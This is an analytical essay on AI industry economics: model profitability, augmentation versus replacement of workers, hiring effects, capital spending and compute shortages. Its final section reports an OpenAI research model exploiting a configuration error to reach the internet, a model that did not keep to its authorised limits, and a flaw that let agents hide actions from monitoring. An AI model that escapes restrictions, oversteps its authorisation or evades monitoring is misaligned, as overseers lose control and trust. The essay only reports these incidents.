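Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated whether OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back its cost. Because OpenAI does not report revenue by model, they counted all its revenue from August to December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion, and running the models cost about $4 billion, leaving $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate of $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to cover the research and development spending, not counting salaries and marketing.

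The calculation is rough because nobody can cleanly divide a company's research between its models. Some of the $5 billion will help later models, while some earlier research contributed to GPT-5. Free users also accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing OpenAI used to serve customers. But the model behind GPT-5 did have a short life, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly.

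A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, argues that such losses come from rapid growth rather than from the models themselves. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on running costs. If it uses half its computing to serve customers, the remaining revenue pays for the other half, which it can use for research. Now suppose it has 100 units of computing this year and expects 300 next year, of which 150 will serve customers. To do research on the same scale as next year's sales, it needs 150 units for research this year, more than it has in total. It must therefore borrow or raise money until its computing stops growing so fast.

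Smaller developers' financial accounts are consistent with the importance of scale. The table uses figures Epoch AI compiled for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column divides spending on research computing by the revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Research computing per dollar left |
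|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,500m | $2,700m | $4,100m | $2.30 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53m | $38m | $142m | $9.50 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27m | $9m | $183m | $10.20 |

Anthropic spent far more on research than the other two companies, but its larger revenue covered a greater share of that cost. Three companies at different stages of growth are too few to separate the effect of scale from other differences. The Anthropic figures also come from press reports.

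All three spent several times the share that is optimal in the simple model. In Hao and Merrill's model, with running costs small and γ no lower than −1, the best training budget is at most about 30 cents for each dollar left after running costs. A larger budget makes sense only if the developer expects its market to grow or its research to benefit later models. Anthropic's market did grow, with revenue reaching $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its estimated 85% margin held that quarter, it had about $14.4 billion left after running costs. Its total computing bill, including running costs, was nearly $10 billion, so it spent roughly 50 cents of each remaining dollar on research, down from $2.30 in 2025.

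## Is it cheaper to help people think than to replace them?

AI developers compete with human workers as well as with each other. The Hacker News commenter expected people to win, because having children already produces human-level intelligence cheaply, and anyone who wants more can give a person a digital assistant or an implant. An employer who follows this reasoning chooses augmentation, in which AI makes a person's thinking more productive while the person stays in charge of the task. The alternative is replacement, in which AI does the task alone.

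### What a person costs

The US Department of Agriculture estimated in *Expenditures on Children by Families, 2015* that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 raising a child born that year to age 18. American public schools spent about $15,600 per pupil in 2022, according to the Census Bureau, or roughly $200,000 over 13 years. Raising and schooling one person to 18 therefore costs around $440,000, not counting university or the parents' time. The $500 million spent on one of the largest training runs would cover those costs for about 1,100 people.

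So far the commenter seems to be right, but 1,100 people can do only 1,100 jobs at a time. If each works 2,000 hours a year for 45 years, they will work about 100 million hours in total. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a model could match that total by doing about five minutes' worth of human work for each. People also take 18 years or more to become useful to an employer, while developers release new models every few months.

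An employer has little reason to care about either figure, though. Parents and taxpayers pay to raise the workforce, and few parents have children to increase the supply of intelligence. When an employer chooses between a person and an AI system, the person already exists, so the choice depends on the person's wage and the system's running cost.

### An hour of skilled work

Anthropic (2026) estimated in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, that the tasks people brought to its chat app in February belonged to jobs that paid an average of $47.90 an hour. In the *Same Context, Different Agents* test, a data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra. If a person paid $48 an hour would need an hour for such a task, the agent costs less than a fifth as much.

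But somebody usually has to check the agent's work and redo it when it is wrong. Let c be the cost of running the agent, w the hourly wage, h the hours a person needs to do the task, m the hours a person needs to check the result, and p the chance that the agent succeeds. If a person checks every result and redoes the failures, the average cost of a finished task is

c + w × m + (1 − p) × w × h

This is cheaper than doing the task by hand if

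c + w × m < p × w × h

Running the agent and checking its work must together cost less than the pay they save. The table below applies the formula with invented success rates and checking times.

| Who does the task | Cost of the agent | Human time | Pay for that time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | – | 60 minutes | $48.00 | $48.00 |
| An agent that succeeds half the time, with a 10-minute check | $8.46 | 40 minutes | $32.00 | $40.46 |
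| An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with a 30-minute check | $8.46 | 36 minutes | $28.80 | $37.26 |
| An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with a 10-minute check | $8.46 | 16 minutes | $12.80 | $21.26 |
| An agent that never fails, with no check | $8.46 | None | None | $8.46 |

As the commenter would expect, a person with an agent beats a person alone in all these cases, but the saving ranges from 16% to 56%. Slow checking can cancel out most of the benefit of a good model.

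Here too, the time spent checking can make a cheaper model cost more overall. If GLM, at about 5.5 cents a task, succeeded half the time and each attempt needed a 10-minute check, a finished task would cost about $32, around 50% more than with Astra succeeding 90% of the time. An employer who wants to save on wages may therefore have good reason to buy the best assistant available, although the commenter treated assistance as a way to avoid paying for advanced AI.

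### The case for augmentation

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, set out the idea of augmentation in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. He wanted computers to help people approach complex problems, understand them faster and solve them. In his view, a person's abilities depend on tools, language, methods and training as well as on the brain, so a better tool can change how someone works and thinks. He showed the effect of a worse tool by tying a brick to a pencil, which made writing slow and tiring. He argued that a society with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different ideas.

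Helping people think is economically appealing because they already have general judgement, so the tool has to supply only what they lack. Engelbart also described a limit on this approach. People receive information through "limited sensory channels" and act through equally limited motor channels, so a computer can produce more text than its user has time to read.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues more broadly that AI that extends people's abilities will create more value than AI that imitates them. He asks readers to imagine that an inventor had automated all the work of ancient Greece, such as herding sheep, making pottery and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains in living standards since then have come from doing new things. AI that extends people's abilities also preserves workers'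 bargaining power, since employers still need them.

However, Brynjolfsson was describing what would be best for society, and he feared that the market would favour replacement. The United States taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital, employers want smaller wage bills, and many researchers aim to match human abilities. If he is right about these incentives, buyers may choose replacement even where augmentation would create more value, the opposite of what the commenter predicted.

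The commenter's other suggestion, implants, has worse prospects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that brain surgery risks infection and bleeding, among other things, and that healthy people can get most of the benefits from a device outside the body. The eyes already carry information into the brain very quickly, and a faster connection would not help with the slow part, which is making sense of it. Bostrom expected more from genetic selection of embryos, but the children would take about twenty years to grow up, and moral objections or regulation might delay the technology further. He therefore thought machines would probably reach superintelligence first. His objections to implants do not apply to ordinary digital assistants, which need no surgery and are easy to upgrade.

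### Do people and AI work better together?

Augmentation has a further advantage if a person and an AI system together do better work than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

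On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and AI with 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%, presumably because they overruled it too often when it was right. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

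Most of those systems came before modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier study for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, a somewhat larger gap than in the earlier study.

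AI helped people most in experiments where the AI was better at the task than they were. This complicates the case for augmentation, because in those cases an employer might have got better results by using the AI alone, and would also have saved the wage.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, so the evidence for that conclusion is thinner than the total implies. Comparing the combination with the better of two measured averages is also slightly unfair to it, because the better one may be ahead partly by luck. Experiments need tasks that can be clearly scored, and many tasks in an office job can't be. The agents that gathered the data may have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

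Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In the hotel-review experiment, both judged the same reviews, so the person could add little except errors. An employer who gives AI the parts it does better is replacing people in those parts, even if a person still holds the job. Whether this counts as augmentation or replacement depends partly on whether one looks at the whole job or at its parts.

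### How people use Claude

The Economic Index classifies a conversation as automation if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, works through a task with it or asks it to check something. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which connects Claude directly to other software, was automation, compared with about 50% of use in its chat app. Augmentation in the chat app rose from 52% of conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

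Businesses that build Claude into their own software rely on automation much more than people who chat with it. The trend over time is less clear. Automation fell sharply in the API data between November and February, but PPC Land attributes this to changes in how the Index classified workflows. Much of the API traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits a job into many small requests that the Index counts as different tasks.

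These shares are also a poor measure of replacement. A translator's request that Claude translate a document counts as automation, even if the translator then spends an hour correcting the result. A system that handles customers' billing questions, by contrast, may leave no person working on the task. The Index does not measure how much either use saves in wages.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post in its chat products took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so the difference came mostly from how much people delegated. Claude Code also acted with more autonomy when both products used the same model. An employer can therefore move from augmenting workers towards replacing them by changing the software around a model, without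 waiting for a more capable model.

### Are employers hiring fewer people?

Employment has fallen behind among beginners, who usually earn less than their experienced colleagues. If people were generally cheaper than AI, the lowest-paid workers in each profession should be the least at risk from it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations.

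Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude for automation. Employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it for augmentation. The researchers suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through experience.

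Another possible explanation is rising interest rates, which economists at Google blamed, according to Fortune (2026). To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how young people's employment changed in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for one factor at a time.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
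| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education might explain half of it. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Jobs that need a degree may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the data which is true. Employment in the two groups of occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

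Interviews with employers support the idea that AI affects hiring more than firing. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said someone had lost a job because AI eliminated their role, but about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Ten had hired more because of AI, mostly to install and support it. The companies were all Anthropic customers, so they do not represent employers in general, and nobody can observe how many people they would have hired without AI.

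Most of the benefits the companies described were extra output rather than lower costs. This fits with AI augmenting workers, but a company that produces more with the same staff may still be replacing people, by not hiring staff it would once have needed.

### Better assistants need better models

Even if the commenter is right and employers everywhere prefer augmentation, AI development would not have to stop, because the digital assistants people now use are AI models. In 2011 a person's tools were mostly search engines and spreadsheets, so someone could buy better tools without paying for AI research, whereas buying an assistant today helps pay for the next model.

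People also want more capable assistants for more valuable work. In the March edition of the Index, Anthropic found that users of its chat app chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. The share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a human would earn for the task. The increase was 2.8 points for users of the programming interface, who pay for each token and so have more reason to choose carefully.

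People don't seem to put less effort into working with AI when the work is better paid. Anthropic found in June that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote more in each turn, and users also took about 50% more turns. In these conversations, augmentation increased demand for AI rather than limiting it.

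Augmentation could still limit AI's capability if buyers stopped valuing improvements beyond what a supervised assistant needs. In the example of the hour-long task with a 10-minute check, raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 90% saves $19.20 per task, and raising it from 90% to 100% saves another $4.80. Beyond that, a more capable agent would be worth more to the buyer only if its results were easier to check or it could do harder tasks. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, thinks there is plenty of room for harder tasks. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it.

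Supervision also limits how much AI an employer can use. A person who spends 10 minutes checking each result can handle at most six tasks an hour, however cheap or fast the agents become. In the developer's profit formula, this limits n, the number of uses, because each use takes some of a supervisor's time. But the limit is high: a million supervisors, each checking six tasks an hour for 2,000 hours a year, would account for about $100 billion of AI spending a year at $8.46 a task. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. Even if people checked every result, the AI industry could still grow much larger, provided that running costs leave enough profit to pay for training.

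### When human attention costs more than AI

The strongest argument for replacement is that AI is getting cheaper while human pay isn't falling. If the cost of running the agent falls by 90%, from $8.46 to about 85 cents, the total cost of the hour-long task with a 90% success rate and a 10-minute check falls from $21.26 to $13.65. Human pay's share of that total rises from 60% to 94%. Making the agent free would then save the employer only another 85 cents per task, whereas removing the person could save up to $12.80.

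Anthropic's staff may already be short of attention. In August 2025, its engineers said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks to Claude. A year later, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Reading everything these agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. If the agents produced twice as much, reading it would take the whole week.

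According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for human input. Even an infinitely fast agent would therefore shorten the session by only about 20%. Waiting costs little, since an idle agent produces no tokens, but it delays the work. Employees also devoted 22% of their sessions to setting up, directing and supervising agents in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

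Anthropic is an unusual employer because it sells the agents, knows how to use them and has an interest in advertising them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. Anthropic's experience does not show that most employers are running out of attention. It also doesn't show that Anthropic needs fewer people. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that the company tripled in size in a year. The share of beginners among its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, but total technical hiring grew.

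An employer who wants to save attention must decide when to stop checking. Let D be the cost of a mistake that nobody catches, and suppose that a person who checks the work would always find the mistake and redo the task. Checking then pays only if

D > w × h + w × m / (1 − p)

For the hour-long task with a 10-minute check, the results are as follows.

| Agent's success rate | Checking pays if an uncaught mistake costs more than |
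|---|---|
| 90% | $128 |
| 99% | $848 |
| 99.9% | $8,048 |

An employer whose agent succeeds 90% of the time should let it label holiday photographs unsupervised but have someone check a contract or a medical dose. As the agent becomes more reliable, it becomes worthwhile to stop checking higher-value work too. Capability is therefore worth paying for even after an agent is good enough to work under supervision, because further gains in reliability can remove the cost of the supervisor.

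The calculation assumes a perfect checker, which may make supervision look better than it is. The experiments on combined work suggest that people sometimes reject correct answers from AI, and a tired supervisor will miss some mistakes. But the calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. A thousand copies of a model may all make the same mistake on the same day, and the combined loss could be far greater than that from a thousand separate errors. An employer may keep a supervisor to guard against this, or because a client or a court wants a person to be responsible for the work. The supervisor could catch a widespread failure by checking a sample of the results, which would cost far less than checking them all.

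People will also remain necessary wherever AI can do only part of a job. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, according to McCrory (Fortune, 2026). But if AI takes over half the tasks in a department of ten people, the employer may keep only five of them, each doing only the tasks that AI can't. The number who stay depends on how much extra output customers want.

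## Is money the tightest limit on AI today?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers faced usage limits and outages because the company's servers couldn't keep up.

One way to find a developer's tightest limit is to ask what it would do with another $10 billion. If it could start training a better model at once, the limit is money, but if it would have to wait for chips, the limit is supply. In late 2026 the tightest limit differs between companies, and it will probably change within a few years, because spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate for long.

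### Spending has caught up with cash

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the computing that AI uses. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), their capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

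Epoch AI added Oracle's spending to this total and compared it with the companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. It fitted a steady growth rate to each from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If these trends continue, capital expenditure would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves that estimate about one quarter earlier or later.

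Later figures fit this projection. The Turkish-language article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that the four largest spenders generated $498 billion in operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $496.7 billion on capital expenditure. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Their spending rose during the year, so it probably exceeded their cash flow by the third quarter.

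All these companies still report profits. A company that pays $100 billion for chips expected to last five years loses the cash at once but subtracts only about $20 billion a year from its profit, so the strain appears first in free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure. Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), although its operating cash flow rose 30%.

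The table extends Epoch AI's two growth rates from the point where they meet, with both amounts set to 100 at the start.

| Years after the meeting point | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Share of spending that cash flow covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 170 | 123 | 72% |
| 2 | 289 | 151 | 52% |
| 3 | 491 | 186 | 38% |

The rest has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. By June 2026, the five companies had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Bank of America expects their spending to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 and to exceed their cash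 flow by about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That shortfall is smaller than the trend implies because the bank expects spending to grow more slowly and cash flow to grow faster.

Investors have become warier. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in October, as shareholders doubted that data centres would pay off quickly and borrowing became more expensive. In the same weeks, though, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

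### A tenth of world output in five years

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital expenditure on AI worldwide will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose the share is 0.9% in 2026, spending keeps growing 70% a year and world output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The share would then grow by a factor of about 1.62 (1.70/1.05) each year, reaching 1.5% in 2027, 2.4% in 2028, 3.8% in 2029, 6.2% in 2030 and 10% in 2031.

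Investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, makes up about a quarter of world output. AI would therefore need two-fifths of all investment by 2031 and more than the world's entire output by 2036. If AI spending grew only as fast as the technology companies' cash flow, at 23% a year, it would reach about 2% of world output in 2031 and 10% in the early 2040s.

The 70% growth rate must therefore end, probably within five years, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. This limits how fast spending can rise, but developers could still spend 2% or 3% of world output on AI every year, far more than they spend now, if they earned the money back.

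### Can AI companies still raise money?

OpenAI is further from covering its costs than Anthropic. Its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). With revenue of about $10 billion, it spent roughly $2.10 for every dollar it took in. From the second quarter to the third, its costs grew by about 25% and its revenue by about 50%. If both continued to grow at those rates, its revenue would match its costs in about a year.

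Anthropic roughly breaks even. After an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, it made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third, or 3% of that quarter's revenue. Its reported net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of this came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, which added to the reported loss without any cash leaving the company.

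Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that at the end of June the company held cash equal to 80% of all the money it had ever raised. It then raised another $107.3 billion around its stock-market listing in November. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and lease payments, nearly all for computing. Only $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, so it can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing very quickly.

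Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described how hard that growth is to predict, saying that "really small movements in monthly or weekly growth rates" compound into very different outcomes (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026). A company growing 10% a month will be 9.8 times as large after two years, while one growing 12% a month will be 15.2 times as large. Anthropic has to order its computers before it knows how fast it will grow. If it orders for 12% growth and gets 10%, about a third of its computers will have no paying work.

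Lenders have accepted this risk on a large scale, but mostly with protection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing for Anthropic. Lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If the payments stop, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

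With this protection, lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion of debt, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because lenders of the supported debt also get their money back first.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case is strong for Anthropic, which attracted lenders when its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion, but weaker for deals many times larger. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, with each gigawatt about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the first deal's cost of roughly $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion, and Broadcom would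 have to guarantee some $600 billion of debt to give lenders the same protection. Guarantees move the risk from lenders to suppliers, whose ability to bear losses is also limited.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital rather than computing is now the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey forecast that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and require nearly $7 trillion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing and must raise money to buy it. They have an interest in saying capital is scarce, but it may well be scarcer for them than for Anthropic, which can call on suppliers as large as Google.

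### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the total supply of computing by taking a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimated that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by the chips' power. Adding xAI and the frontier AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still left the total below half. Other uses included choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media, running open-weight models and generating video. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

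If the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches about 40% in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

To keep quadrupling at that point, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its computing output. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, spending would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028 and $8.2 trillion in 2029, more than 6% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

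A slowdown of this kind would be gradual. Suppose the world's stock of computing has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, and no chips wear out. Because each dollar buys more computing than before, the stock still grows by 93% in the first year, 68% in the second and 56% in the third. Developers could also keep finding better algorithms and training new models with the chips they have. They would lose the fourfold yearly growth that has supported recent progress, but the best models could still improve.

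### Bigger projects take longer

Investors might spend a trillion dollars on more computing immediately if they were sure it would pay off, but uncertain returns can make a gradual expansion profitable when an immediate one isn't. As an invented example, suppose that a $1,000 billion project has a 30% chance of earning $2,000 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Building it all at once loses $400 billion on average. But if the first $100 billion of construction reveals whether the project will work, the investor can stop there after bad news and spend the other $900 billion only after good news. The average result is then a gain of 0.3 × (2,000 − 900) − 100, or $230 billion.

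This caution slows expansion. Epoch AI argued, using figures from mid-2025, that each tenfold expansion of a developer's computing adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a project and using it. The table gives Epoch's estimates. In the last column, I assume that investors pay for a tenfold expansion and wait until it is finished before ordering the next.

| What the expansion needs | Spending on computing | Lead time | Resulting growth per year |
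|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | 100-fold |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 3.2- to 10-fold |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years | 2.2- to 3.2-fold |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 3.2-fold |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 1.6- to 1.8-fold |

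Caution hardly slows a developer down at small scales, but at $300 billion it keeps growth below a doubling each year, even when investors like every result they see. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030 if its recent growth continued, or around 2035 if longer lead times slowed it.

Developers can shorten the wait. xAI built Colossus, its first large data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Investors may also judge a project by tests of the models or by early sales, before all of it opens. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be only half as large as it estimated.

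The slowdown has not reached OpenAI so far. Epoch AI's projection assumed that OpenAI's spending on computing would grow about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Anthropic has likewise signed contracts worth many times its revenue without waiting to see what each expansion earns. Both companies could still slow down later, since they have not finished most of the projects with the longest lead times.

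### When is a shortage a matter of price?

Microsoft, for example, had money it couldn't spend. In October it cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

A chip shortage can be an economic limit for one developer but a technical limit, meaning one that unlimited money can't lift, for all developers together. One developer with unlimited money could outbid the others for chips that already exist. Anthropic did something like this when it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. Anthropic could get around the shortage by paying a high price, but the deal added no chips to the world's supply. If every developer had unlimited money, they would only bid up the rent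 on the same machines.

By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% during the year. A developer whose budget quadruples while prices rise 30% still gets about 3.1 times as much computing. High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so a shortage that money can't fix this year may disappear in four or five years.

Memory is one of the scarcest parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. It accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that three companies dominate the memory industry, and that the investment bank Jefferies thinks they have gained unprecedented power to set prices.

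This shortage limits how many people can use the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once if they all used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. The shortage therefore affects buyers much less if they will accept a less capable model.

The main difficulty with electricity is how long it takes to get more of it. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the construction cost spread over five years, operating costs are about a tenth of the total. Even if electricity were the only operating cost, doubling its price would raise the total by about 10%, which a developer with eager customers could easily pay. But the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. The company building data centres for Anthropic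 spread the work over five sites in part because several landowners and builders already had grid connections.

The shortage doesn't raise the price that many users pay. A subscriber on a flat $20 monthly plan who uses AI ten times as much as another costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so the provider sets usage limits, according to an expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Providers also send easy questions to smaller models. These measures ration the use of capable AI, but they can protect the development of better models, because developers can use any chips they don't need for customers to do research.

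### Pauses for safety

Some limits on AI in 2026 came from security problems rather than money or supply. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The company disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

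OpenAI also halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

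Neither more money nor a better training method would have ended these pauses at once, because the developers already had working systems that they judged unsafe to train or release. But the delays were short. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, losing 11 days of progress leaves it about 6% shorter. The financial cost was modest too. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's computing costs about $1.5 billion over 11 days, and the company kept using much of that computing to serve customers.

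Some problems also remained after the pauses. On 22 October, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the testers had not checked the fixes. If developers pause again for each new weakness, the delays could add up.

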